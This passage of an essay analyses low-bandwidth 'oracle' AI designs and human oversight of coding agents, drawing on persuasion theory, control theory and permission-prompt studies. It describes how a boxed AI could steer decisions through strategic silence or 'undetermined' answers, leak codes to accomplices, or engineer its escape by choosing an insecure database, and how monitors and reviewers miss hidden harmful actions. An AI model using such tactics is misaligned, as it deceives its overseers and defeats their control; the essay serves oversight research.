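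These models were less capable than the superhuman mind Yudkowsky was impersonating, and each had little time to learn about its reader. The draft-picking model learned from about 56,000 conversations with strangers, each lasting a few minutes, while people send ChatGPT tens of thousands of times that many messages every day.

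## Whether a few bits are enough to steer a decision

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom pointed out that even an oracle limited to "yes", "no" and "undetermined" could push research in a direction of its choosing by repeatedly answering "undetermined".

An oracle could steer the decision without lying. Suppose 50 of the foundation's 1,024 proposals would succeed, and the director asks about the proposals one at a time and funds the first that gets a "yes". The oracle can choose which of the 50 gets funded by truthfully answering "no" about the failures, "undetermined" about the other good proposals and "yes" about its pick. Choosing among 50 options takes 5.6 bits. The director can't easily tell these refusals from real ignorance, since some questions really are too hard for the oracle.

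If the designers remove "undetermined" as an allowed answer, the oracle has to lie to steer. It must answer "no" about every good proposal the director reaches before the one the oracle favours. People could catch some of those lies by funding a few of the rejected proposals. But without "undetermined", an honest oracle would have to guess whenever it didn't know.

### Spelling out a program

Another argument against yes-or-no oracles is that someone could use one to get a whole program, since any program is a string of zeros and ones. In this scenario, the oracle answers honestly until people trust it completely. Someone who wants a program then asks "Is the first bit 1?", "Is the second bit 1?" and so on. The foundation's 10,000-line grant program, stored at the usual eight bits per character, would take 3.2 million questions. A person asking one a second would need 37 days without stopping,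 but software asking 1,000 a second would finish in under an hour.

The argument is right that limiting the size of each answer doesn't limit the total information the oracle can send. A program sent bit by bit is no safer than the same program sent all at once. But the oracle can't send it unless people ask for each bit, and critics wondered why anyone would ask such questions millions of times. Episodic reward also helps, if the oracle has really adopted it as its goal, because people settle the reward for each bit long before anyone runs the program.

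Controlling the questions limits the oracle's influence whatever its motives are. Suppose the foundation allows itself 20 yes-or-no questions. If each question depends on the earlier answers, then 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^19 = 1,048,575 different questions could come up, and the oracle's answers determine which 20 the staff ask. If the staff write all 20 beforehand, a colleague can read them in a few minutes and strike out any whose answer would be part of a program. The oracle sends at most 20 bits in both cases, but it can't influence what those bits are about if the questions are fixed. However, good research questions usually depend on what people have just learned.

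### The prosecutor and the judge

Economists have worked out how much a persuader can influence a reader with very few messages, even when the reader is perfectly rational and knows what the persuader wants. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants correct verdicts. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses which tests to order and which witnesses to call, but must report the result honestly.

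The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation, and convicts the 30% who are guilty if the investigation is perfect. The prosecutor gets the most convictions from a biased investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, the judge then convicts 60, of whom 30 are innocent.

| | Guilty | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
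| Report points to guilt | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Report points to innocence | 0 | 40 | 40 |

When the report points to guilt, the chance that the defendant is guilty is exactly 50%, so the judge convicts. She convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. Her verdicts are right 70% of the time, no more often than if she had acquitted everyone without reading the report. The report has only two possible messages, and on average it reduces her uncertainty about guilt by 0.28 bits.

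The prosecutor can't push the figure above 60%, because the judge's beliefs after the report must average out to her belief before it. If she convicts a fraction q of defendants and at least half of those are guilty, then q × 0.5 can't exceed the 0.3 who are guilty in total. In general, when the prior (the reader's initial belief) is below the threshold for acting,

q ≤ prior / threshold

A judge who convicts only at 95% certainty would convict at most 31.6% of defendants, nearly all of them guilty. Readers who require such high certainty are therefore much harder to steer, regardless of the number of messages.

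### A list as long as the menu

Having more than two possible messages wouldn't help the prosecutor. Suppose he could send any of 1,000 reports. He could replace every report that leads the judge to convict with the word "convict", and every other report with "acquit". When the judge hears "convict", she doesn't know which report it replaced. But any of those reports would have made her at least 50% sure of guilt, so she is at least 50% sure now and still convicts.

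Kamenica and Gentzkow prove in general that whatever a persuader can achieve with any set of messages, it can also achieve by recommending actions that the reader then has good reason to take. A persuader therefore never needs more messages than the reader has actions, since that many are enough to recommend every action directly, as *Algorithms for Persuasion with Limited Communication* (2020) notes. The foundation can fund any one of 1,024 proposals, so an oracle with 1,024 possible answers has as much of this persuasive power as one that writes books. If the decision is only whether to fund a particular proposal, one bit is enough.

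(A book could still flatter or exhaust the director in ways that a rational reader would not respond to, and it could influence what the director does apart from the grant. The theorem doesn't cover either.)

This result depends on the prosecutor reporting the investigation honestly, but nothing forces an oracle to be honest. If the director knew that the oracle would say anything to get its favourite funded, its answers would not influence the decision. But a long record of past answers could serve the same purpose as the prosecutor's known investigation. If "yes" has been right 60% of the time and the director funds anything with a better than even chance, the director will keep following the oracle even though it is often wrong. A director who mistakenly thought the oracle was always honest would follow every "yes", so the formula does not protect a reader who trusts the oracle too much.

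*Bayesian Persuasion With Costly Information Acquisition* (Matysková and Montes, 2021) shows that access to other sources of information can sometimes leave a reader worse off. In its model, the reader can spend resources to learn more after hearing from the persuader, and the persuader does best to reveal enough that the reader never does. The possibility of checking also hurts the persuader.

### Fewer messages than choices

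A list shorter than the menu can reduce the oracle's power. *Persuasion with Coarse Communication* (Aybas and Turkel, 2019) studies this with readers who have a safe default and several risky alternatives. Suppose the foundation can pay for a trial of treatment A, B or C, or keep its money. The director thinks at most one treatment works, with a 20% chance for each and a 40% chance that none does. The director will pay for a trial only if at least 50% sure that the treatment works. The oracle wants a trial to go ahead and doesn't care which.

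If the oracle always told the truth, there would be a trial 60% of the time. With the three messages "A", "B" and "C", it can get a trial every time by naming the treatment that works, if there is one, and otherwise picking a name at random. Each name is then right 60% of the time, which is enough for the director to go ahead, so a fourth message would not help the oracle.

If the oracle can send only two messages, its best plan is to answer "A" 40% of the time, wrongly in half of those cases, and "none" otherwise. It then gets a trial 40% of the time, less often than if it had answered honestly from a full list. The limit protects the foundation but also prevents it from ever hearing about B or C.

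Aybas and Turkel also prove that, in general, adding one message to a list of m increases the persuader's payoff by at most a fraction 2 / (m − 1). A third message can therefore at most triple the payoff, an eleventh can add at most 22%, and the 1,024th can add at most 0.2%. So striking one option off a long list hardly weakens an oracle. Cutting the list from 1,024 options to 32 might weaken it a great deal, since many small losses add up, but the theorem doesn't guarantee any loss.

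*Persuasion with Limited Communication* (2016) finds that having too few messages makes the persuader much less effective in some situations. It also proves that coming close to the best scheme for a given number of messages is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. This difficulty offers little protection in a case like the three treatments, which anyone can solve on paper.

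An oracle can get more influence from a limited number of messages by handling many decisions at once. *Persuasion with limited communication capacity* (Le Treust and Tomala, 2017) describes a firm that wants investors to approve as many of its projects as possible. Half the projects are good. A good project earns the investors 1 and a bad one loses them 7, so they approve a project only if they are at least 7/8 sure it is good. With one message per project, which can take two values, the firm can get 4/7 (57%) of its projects approved, matching the formula above.

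If the investors allow only half as many messages as there are projects, the firm could report on half its projects and give up on the rest, for an approval rate of 29%. It does better by sending one message per pair of projects, recommending the pair whenever both are good and one time in six when only one is. Each project in a recommended pair is then good with probability 7/8, and the approval rate rises to 33%. In very large batches the rate can approach 52%, so halving the number of messages then lowers the approval rate by only about 5 percentage points. The investors could bring it back down to 29% by choosing half the projects themselves, deciding on each before hearing about the next, and rejecting the other half.

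### Readers who would rather not read

The judge gains nothing from the prosecutor's report, so if reading it takes any effort, she should acquit without reading it. The prosecutor then has to make the report worth reading. If the judge convicts a fraction q of defendants, including all the guilty ones, her verdicts are right 1.3 − q of the time. This improves on the 70% she gets by acquitting everyone by 0.6 − q. If the effort of reading is as bad for her as five extra wrong verdicts in every hundred, the prosecutor can get convictions for at most 55% of defendants instead of 60%.

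More elaborate models support the same conclusion. In *Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver* (Dall'Ara, 2024), the reader chooses how much effort to make. The paper finds that, for a common kind of persuasion scheme, the persuader reveals more when attention takes a little effort than when it takes none. *Persuading a Rationally Inattentive Agent* (Bloedel and Segal, 2021) finds that the persuader also tends to reveal more as attention takes more effort, and that a bare recommendation can fail because the reader sometimes ignores it.

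This protection is weakest for low-bandwidth oracles, since reading the word "yes" takes almost no effort. But an oracle that can only pick from a short list can't add distracting details. According to Bloedel, in *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience*, a sender whose interests differ from the reader's can gain by supplying such details, which make the reader more likely to make mistakes.

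### What a controller can do with one bit

Control theory has a limit of its own, which depends on what a controller knows. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, compare controllers that observe the system they act on, like a thermostat, with controllers that don't, like a heater on a timer. They measure control by how far it reduces the system's entropy, or in other words how much more predictable the system becomes. They prove that

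reduction with observation ≤ best reduction without observation + I

where I is the mutual information between the controller and the system. Each bit of observation therefore gives at most one extra bit of control.

A coin under a cup is equally likely to show heads or tails, and a controller can either turn it over or leave it alone. If the controller can't look, the odds stay at 50/50 whatever it does. If it looks first, it gains one bit and can make sure the coin shows heads, which removes one bit of uncertainty. A controller has to observe a chaotic system constantly. If small errors double at every step, it needs at least one new bit per step just to stop them growing.

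But some actions need no observation. Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* gives the example of a hand brake, which stops a car whatever its speed. So the best reduction in entropy without observation can already be large. An oracle that has read much of the internet also starts with a lot of information about the world, so the theorem limits it only if designers restrict what it learns as well as what it can answer.

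The theorem might suggest that 50 bits of knowledge can never give an AI more than 50 extra bits of steering. In a later, more precise version, a system is given a random goal and acts, and its steering is the number of bits an observer could learn about the goal from the outcome. The conjecture was that letting the system observe N more bits would raise this number by at most N.

Learning a few bits can increase a system's influence by far more than a few bits. For example, a machine might display any million-bit message that comes with the right 50-bit password. A system that doesn't know the password has about one chance in a quadrillion of guessing it, so on average it gets about a billionth of a bit through. A system that has seen the password can get all million bits through. This doesn't contradict Touchette and Lloyd, because they measure predictability. A machine that ignores every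 wrong password is already completely predictable, and the password only changes who decides what it displays.

Defenders of restricting an AI's inputs replied that the password is useful only to an agent that can act on it. The password alone is worth 50 bits, they argued, and the rest comes from what the agent can learn or unlock afterwards, which a good enough box would prevent. This reply doesn't quite fit the example, where the million bits are the agent's own message and it has nothing more to learn. It works better for limits on output, because an oracle confined to ten-bit answers couldn't send a million-bit message even if it knew the password.

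The oracle might still pass the password to someone or something that could use it and make all the later choices. Five ten-bit answers could spell out all 50 bits to anyone who knew to read them as a code. A single ten-bit answer almost certainly couldn't convey the password, because it can stand for only 1,024 of the possible passwords. If people wrote the list without knowing the password, the chance that it includes the right one is about one in a trillion. Short lists therefore protect well against dangers as rare as a correct password, but do little against more common ones, such as one bad proposal among a thousand.

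### Questions with only one acceptable answer

The persuader and the password-holder can both choose what to send, so the best reply to these arguments is to ask the oracle only questions that leave it no choice of answer.

The best-known design of this kind is the Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle, named after the standard axioms of set theory, from which mathematicians can derive almost all of mathematics. The AI tries to prove a theorem, and a separate program checks the proof, discards it, and outputs only a 1 if it was valid or a 0 if not. The design comes from an imagined argument in which Alice keeps proposing safer oracles, including one that answers in only a few bits, and Bob keeps finding flaws. Bob accepts that the provability oracle might be safe. Whether the theorem follows from the axioms was settled before anyone switched the AI on, so a 1 can't carry any message of the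 AI's own.

The same method works for other problems in NP, such as the delivery company's rounds, but only when the answer is "yes". A workable schedule is quickly checkable evidence, called a certificate, that the rounds fit into a day, but there may be no short certificate that they don't.

Interactive proofs can verify a "no" as well, by letting the checker ask the AI random questions. In a standard example, the AI tells a colour-blind checker that two balls are different colours. The checker hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks the AI whether they were swapped. If the balls are really the same colour, the AI can only guess, and it has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 rounds. Computer scientists have proved that checkers of this kind can verify the answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can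 solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The delivery problem is in PSPACE, whether the answer is "yes" or "no". It is unclear how much extra computing the AI would need to answer the checker's questions.

Once both answers are reliable, people can safely collect a whole design bit by bit. Suppose designs are three-bit strings, and only 011, 101 and 110 meet the specification. People ask whether any valid design begins with 0, and the oracle answers yes. They ask whether any begins with 00, and it answers no, so the second digit must be 1. They ask about 010, and it answers no again, so the design is 011. This is the first valid design in numerical order, and the oracle can't replace it with 110 even if 110 would suit it better. A 400,000-bit program would take about 400,000 questions, but the checker would accept only one answer to each.

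A design that the oracle didn't choose can still be dangerous by accident if the specification leaves out something important. People can also use the oracle for harm through the questions they ask, because this kind of oracle would be very good at finding security flaws and breaking ciphers for anyone.

### A random filter

Many useful questions have a huge number of acceptable answers, and picking the first in numerical order may be impractical. A 2024 proposal deals with this by ruling out most answers at random. It assumes people have a program that can recognise an acceptable answer, but that a few acceptable answers are traps which only the oracle can identify.

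Before the oracle starts work, people randomly choose a hash function, a rule that assigns every possible answer to one of b groups in a way that looks arbitrary. They accept an answer only if it is in group 0. If S is the number of acceptable answers and D the number of dangerous ones among them, then

chance that any dangerous answer survives ≤ D / b

chance that no acceptable answer survives < b / S

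Suppose there are a trillion acceptable answers, of which 1,000 are dangerous, and b is a billion. Then about 1,000 acceptable answers survive. The chance that any of them is dangerous is at most one in a million, and the chance that no answer survives is below one in a thousand.

The counting bound gives the same figure. A random acceptable answer has a one-in-a-billion chance of being dangerous, and a list of 1,000 raises that chance to at most one in a million. The hash function effectively produces a short list for questions where nobody could write one by hand.

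However, b is hard to choose because nobody knows S or D in advance. If b is too large, the oracle finds nothing, but lowering b until it answers would reward a hostile oracle for refusing. The proposal includes comparing several different oracles to catch those that withhold answers.

The method also depends on dangerous answers being rare. One critic argued that they are common, because most plans are insecure unless someone works hard to secure them. In the critic's example, people ask for a plan to cure cancer, and the oracle can only choose between two respectable databases. One comes without a proper password, and people often forget to set one. The oracle picks that database, hackers copy the oracle's files, and it is soon running on computers all over the world. The proposal's author replied that people can guard against such carelessness with ordinary precautions, such as keeping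 the oracle's files on a different machine from the one that carries out the plan. The filter is meant for answers that a clever enemy has picked for a hidden purpose. But it can't do much if dangerous answers are as common as the critic claims. If even 1% of acceptable answers are dangerous, a surviving list of 1,000 contains about ten of them.

### Keeping quiet

Even a provability oracle can decide whether to answer, and also when, unless people hold every result until a fixed time. It can therefore send one bit with each question it could answer, by supplying a proof or staying silent. Over 8,000 such questions, that adds up to a kilobyte.

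If the director demanded a proof that a proposal would succeed, the oracle could no longer recommend a bad one. But it could still choose which of the 50 good proposals the foundation funds by staying silent about the other 49. This is the same problem as the "undetermined" answer, except that the oracle doesn't have to lie.

People could respond by scrapping any oracle that fails to answer and building another. This would put pressure on an oracle that could have answered, but people don't know how hard a question is until somebody has answered it. More speculatively, the old and new oracles might collude, as the pair of five-bit oracles could. People could also commit beforehand to a full sequence of questions and ask all of them whatever happens. An oracle's silence could then keep them from learning a fact, but it couldn't change which question they ask next. However, they would need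 to know at the start which questions will matter, and if they knew that, they might already be close to a solution.

### Testing the charge of uselessness

Bob's last objection to Alice's oracle is that it is useless. Alice suggests asking it whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable, and Bob asks how that would save the world. He thinks such an oracle would have advanced some areas of mathematics by decades, but his own field, the theory of safe AI, by only a week or a month, because researchers there spend most of their effort working out which theorem to prove.

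Bernhard Riemann's 1859 hypothesis limits how far the number of primes below a given size can stray from a standard estimate. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several checking programs had confirmed every step.

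Nobody has read the proof in the ordinary sense. Alpöge tried to produce an English version, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). At two minutes a page, reading it would take over four years of full-time work. Romero writes that people know that the hypothesis is true but not how or why. So far they have therefore learned little more than the single bit that a provability oracle would have given them.

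That bit is valuable because number theorists have proved many results that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and a reliable "yes" turns all of them into established theorems at once. A one-bit oracle can therefore be useful to mathematics, and Bob didn't quite deny this. His complaint was about fields where nobody can state the question. The proof doesn't answer that complaint, because the Riemann hypothesis had already been stated exactly for 167 years.

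The work also differed greatly from giving a boxed oracle a theorem and waiting for a 1. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the work out of an easier area of mathematics and into another in which a pair of ideas had a chance of combining. Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. A boxed oracle would have had to work without that guidance. The safe procedure would also have been to destroy the proof, but Alpöge published all of it, and other people and AIs can now search it for new methods.

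Someone also has to make sure the checker is checking the right thing. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, pointed out on the day of the announcement that experts would still need to compare the theorem stated in Lean with the one mathematicians meant. For the Riemann hypothesis, this means reading a compact statement and the definitions behind it. If the foundation wanted a certified program to manage its grants, it would first have to specify everything the program should do and must never do, and then check that specification just as carefully.

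## Whether people check what they approve, and whether slower output would help

A human reader can only catch a bad answer by reading it. Coding agents give the best evidence on whether people read what they approve, because these agents often need a user's permission before they run a command, and their makers can count how often users grant it.

### How often people say yes

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accepted 93% of its permission prompts. A later count in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97%. These rates don't prove that users approve prompts without reading them, because a careful user would also approve 97% if 97% of the commands were safe. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude submits for approval. They may just prefer a different approach, but they have to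 look at the plan to know that.

Many people avoid approval prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them entirely. About half of active command-line users have written rules that approve some commands in advance, and many of these rules cover every command that begins with "python", which in practice allows almost anything. OpenAI has the same problem with its own staff, according to Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, someone who approves the command "python3 setup.py" approves whatever code that file contains.

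Experienced users are less likely to approve each step an agent takes but more likely to interrupt it. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to 9%. (A turn is the work Claude does after an instruction until it next stops.) Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users watch the agent and intervene when something goes wrong. That can work for a long task, but a deletion that takes half a second is over before a user can interrupt it.

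Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. How closely the practitioners checked an agent depended on how much they trusted it, how important the task was and how rushed they were. The paper also cites evidence that teams merge changes written with AI faster, and with fewer comments, than changes written by people alone. This could mean either better code or hastier reviews. In an eye-tracking study the paper cites, developers looked longer at code labelled as AI-written but didn't review it more thoroughly overall.

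### One dangerous command

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it. Anthropic tested for it with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. A separate model that automatically checks each action blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

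Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. So tiredness or habit lowered the rate, but even fresh testers approved about five in six. Reading speed can't explain much of this, because most permission prompts show a single line that takes a couple of seconds to read, and the agent had to wait for an answer.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also ran the study on its own product while preparing to make the automatic checker the default. Its data from real use show a similar result, though less clearly. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the checker. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing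 different things.

People did much better in an experiment by Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the agent's user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and still allowed 94% of the necessary actions. They spent 142 seconds on all 18, or about eight seconds each. It probably helped that the prompts were few and in plain language, and that supervising was the whole task. (Some of the approvals may also have been sincere, since a traveller might well want the lounge pass.)

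Fewer prompts didn't make Yan's participants more careful. In a second group, a model approved eight of the necessary actions and left ten decisions to people, who blocked 53.9% of the overreach. People in a third group first wrote standing rules, which cut the prompts to about eleven. They mostly chose "ask" in those rules, then approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Yan recruited some of the third group separately, so that comparison is less reliable.

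Naito, whose argument comes next, cites two broader results. An experiment by Horowitz and Kahn, with 9,000 participants in nine countries, found that trust in AI and self-confidence were major drivers of automation bias. A review of 35 studies found that explanations and feedback about when to trust a system didn't reduce automation bias.

### Naito's case for slowing down

Naito (2026), in *The Supervision Paradox*, argues that human oversight becomes a formality once an AI produces more than people can check. The argument assumes that the law will keep holding people liable for what AI produces, that a person can check only a limited amount per hour, and that competition will push the AI's output rate far above that limit. People would then still sign everything off and take the blame for mistakes, but without any real control.

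Naito adds that reviewers who read a lot of AI output come to treat its regular style as normal, and so miss more errors even when paying attention. Since nobody notices the errors, nothing discourages companies from producing still more. Eventually the accumulated errors cause visible damage, and courts and regulators react abruptly.

The expected loss is p × N × L, where p is the chance that an error gets through, N is the number of outputs and L is the damage per error. Suppose a regulator reviews 1,000 drug applications a year and wrongly approves a harmful drug in 0.1% of cases, which is one a year. If AI raises the number of applications to 100,000 and better screening cuts the error rate to 0.01%, the regulator approves ten harmful drugs a year. Naito treats liability and C_max as fixed and holds that p can never reach zero, which leaves only the output rate to control:

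V_eff = min(V, C_max)

The AI should produce no more than people can check. Naito applies this rule only to fields where errors are very harmful and nobody can formally verify an answer, which excludes mathematics with machine-checked proofs.

The drug example leaves out the benefits. A hundred times as many applications might also bring many more useful medicines, and these could save more people than the nine extra harmful drugs would kill. People can also control things other than the output rate. A bank's daily payment cap, for instance, reduces L without slowing anyone down.

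The evidence is thin, and Naito describes the argument as a conditional proposition rather than a completed empirical study. The paper's data, about 25,000 records of preprints (papers released before peer review) in twelve fields, show output accelerating most where physical work doesn't limit it. They don't measure how well anyone checked that output.

Naito's follow-up, *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), replaces V with V multiplied by the mental effort each item requires, since ten complex contracts can take longer to check than a thousand simple ones. It also narrows the claim to fields where anyone can submit work. Naito accepts that better supervision may be enough where the number of users is limited, as with doctors using AI for diagnosis. In a simulation, limiting the flow worked better than strengthening supervision in 90.8% of 1,000 random sets of parameters, but it is only illustrative and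 depends on the model's assumptions.

In the experiment with paid testers, most approved the dangerous command even though a permission prompt already slows the agent to the speed at which a person answers. Capping output at C_max would give reviewers enough time to read, but they could still approve the output without reading it.

Reviewers also have less reason to look as faults become rarer. *Flow-by-Flow* cites a proof by Bastani and Cachon that the pay needed to motivate checking grows without limit as AI becomes more accurate. Suppose a reviewer must expect to earn at least £1 for checking an output to be worth the effort, and the only reward is a bonus for each fault found. The bonus has to be at least £100 if one output in 100 is faulty, and at least £10,000 if one in 10,000 is. An employer could bring the bonus back down to about £100 by planting a known fault in every hundredth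 output, much as Anthropic's experimenters did, and paying reviewers for finding those too.

### How many readers one agent needs

Someone trying to read everything at 238 words a minute could get through about 114,000 words in an eight-hour day, or 700,000 to 1 million bits. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that Claude Code writes an average of 2,400 words for each instruction, and 3,200 in sessions with expert users. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The average is probably much longer, since a few turns run for over 45 minutes, so the table also shows the result for three-minute turns.

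| One agent working for eight hours | 45-second turns | 3-minute turns |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | 640 | 160 |
| Words written | 1,536,000 | 384,000 |
| Readers needed at 238 words a minute | 13 | 3.4 |
| Readers needed at 10 seconds per line of code | 80 | 20 |

The last row is calculated as if all the output were code, with 40 characters to a line and ten seconds to read each line, as for the foundation's grant program. It is probably too high, because much of the output is prose and agents later discard or rewrite some of it. On the other hand, nobody can read attentively for eight hours without a break.

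Some people run many agents at once. *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the heaviest 1% of daily users at OpenAI each generate more than 60 hours of agent work a day. If those agents write as fast as Claude Code, each of these users would need 25 to 100 people just to read the output at ordinary speed.

A single reader could keep up only if the agent worked for no more than 36 minutes of the eight-hour day if each turn took 45 seconds, or about 2 hours 20 minutes if each took three minutes. But if an oracle answered only one question a day, a director could read a ten-page answer in about 20 minutes and have the rest of the day to check it.

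### Reading only some of it

People could save their attention for the actions that matter most. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of agents' actions on its public developer interface are irreversible. An agent that takes ten actions per turn for 640 turns would take about 51 irreversible actions in eight hours, which leaves a single reader over nine minutes for each. This makes slowing down look much more practical, provided that something other than the reader can identify the irreversible actions. Claude made the classifications behind Anthropic's estimate, and an edit that is easy to undo may do permanent damage once someone runs the program.

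Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who gets tired. The reviewer is perfect for the first 25 actions, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. Sending every action for review let through 57% of the dangerous ones, while sending only the riskiest 64% of actions let through 42%. An attacker who hid one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones succeeded 40% of the time when the system sent most routine actions for review. Unlike the simulated reviewer, Anthropic's testers were far from perfect even when fresh. The results also depend on the assumed pattern of fatigue, which Turan didn't measure in people.

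Random sampling is another way to read less. If people read a fraction s of the outputs and spot a fault in a faulty one with probability d, the chance that they catch at least one of k faulty outputs is

1 − (1 − s × d)^k

With one reader for an agent that needs 13, s is 1/13. If the reader spots 80% of faults, the chance of catching a single faulty output is only about 6%, but the chance of catching at least one of 50 faulty outputs is 96%. Sampling therefore works well against recurring faults but badly against an AI that needs to misbehave only once. If the reader is as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, the chance of catching at least one of 50 falls to 41%.

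Reviewers tend to miss the same things, which limits how much adding more of them would help. If each independently caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, about 15 of them would match the automatic checker's 89%. But the testers refused 15% of the commands that the checker blocked and only 5% of those it let through. Requiring approval from both a tester and the checker would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the checker alone.

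### Letting software check

Automatic tests run a program on chosen cases and compare the results with the right answers. They are fast and fatigue doesn't affect them, but they catch only the faults that someone thought to test for. AI reviewers can look for other faults, but their results are uneven. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude found five textbook bugs every time, but its detection rate for bugs that took specialist knowledge to recognise ranged from 0% to 100%. One function interpolated rates by the wrong method, and in all five reviews Claude criticised something else and declared the code correct. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models reviewing their own code recognised 70 of 89 security flaws that a theorem-proving program had confirmed.

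Anthropic's automatic checker missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, and OpenAI's missed about 10% of artificial cases. Trębacz and colleagues warn that OpenAI's checker doesn't protect against a model that hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless, or do damage without triggering a review.

*Flow-by-Flow* objects that using AI to check AI only moves the problem, because a person still has to decide whether to accept the checker's verdict. But people can measure a checker's reliability by testing it on thousands of planted faults, without reading each of its later verdicts. However, a capable AI might choose a fault unlike any the testers planted. People may also stop checking for themselves. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists judged AI-written reviews of research papers, and one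 expert reported using Claude Code to check whether the AI's criticisms were valid.

### A summary is another short answer

A director who can't read a 10,000-line program might ask an AI for a 200-word summary. The summary contains less than 1% as much information as the program, so the same summary could describe both a program with no hidden behavior and one that secretly pays the oracle.

An AI-written summary is also a low-bandwidth oracle's answer, and it has the same weakness. The AI chooses what to mention, and the director can't see what it left out. If the only decision is whether to run the program, one misleading bit ("safe") is enough to sway that decision, just as the prosecutor needed only two possible reports. Having a second AI write the summary helps only if the second AI neither shares the first one's blind spots nor cooperates with it.

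Anthropic had a similar worry about its automatic checker, so it shows the checker the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to make a bad decision. When Anthropic tried including the agent's messages and the results of its actions, the checker did worse.

Some summaries don't depend on an AI's choices. A simple program could list every account the grant software can pay, and the director could compare this list with the approved applicants. That works for facts people know to ask about in advance. Plans are short enough to read, and users do scrutinise them, but a plan describes only what the agent says it will do. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research showing that the action a user approves can differ from the one the system carries out.

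### The price of waiting

Companies have strong reasons not to slow their agents down. At businesses that adopted Claude Code's automatic checker, programmers who used it proposed about 25% more code changes, though busier programmers may also be more likely to use it. One engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* runs three or four sessions at once and checks them when necessary. Trębacz and colleagues report that automatic review makes OpenAI's agents stop for human approval about 200 times less often.

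Slowing agents down can also make them less safe if users can bypass the delay. Trębacz and colleagues describe people who grew frustrated with the prompts and gave the agent full access, which removed the protection. A waiting period would work only if users couldn't turn it off, and a company that imposed one might lose customers to a faster competitor. Even if every company had to impose one, the delay would do harm in some cases, such as when a hospital is waiting for a diagnosis or a security team is waiting for a repair.

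In August 2026, Anthropic made automatic review the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. It still recommends that people themselves review Claude's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.
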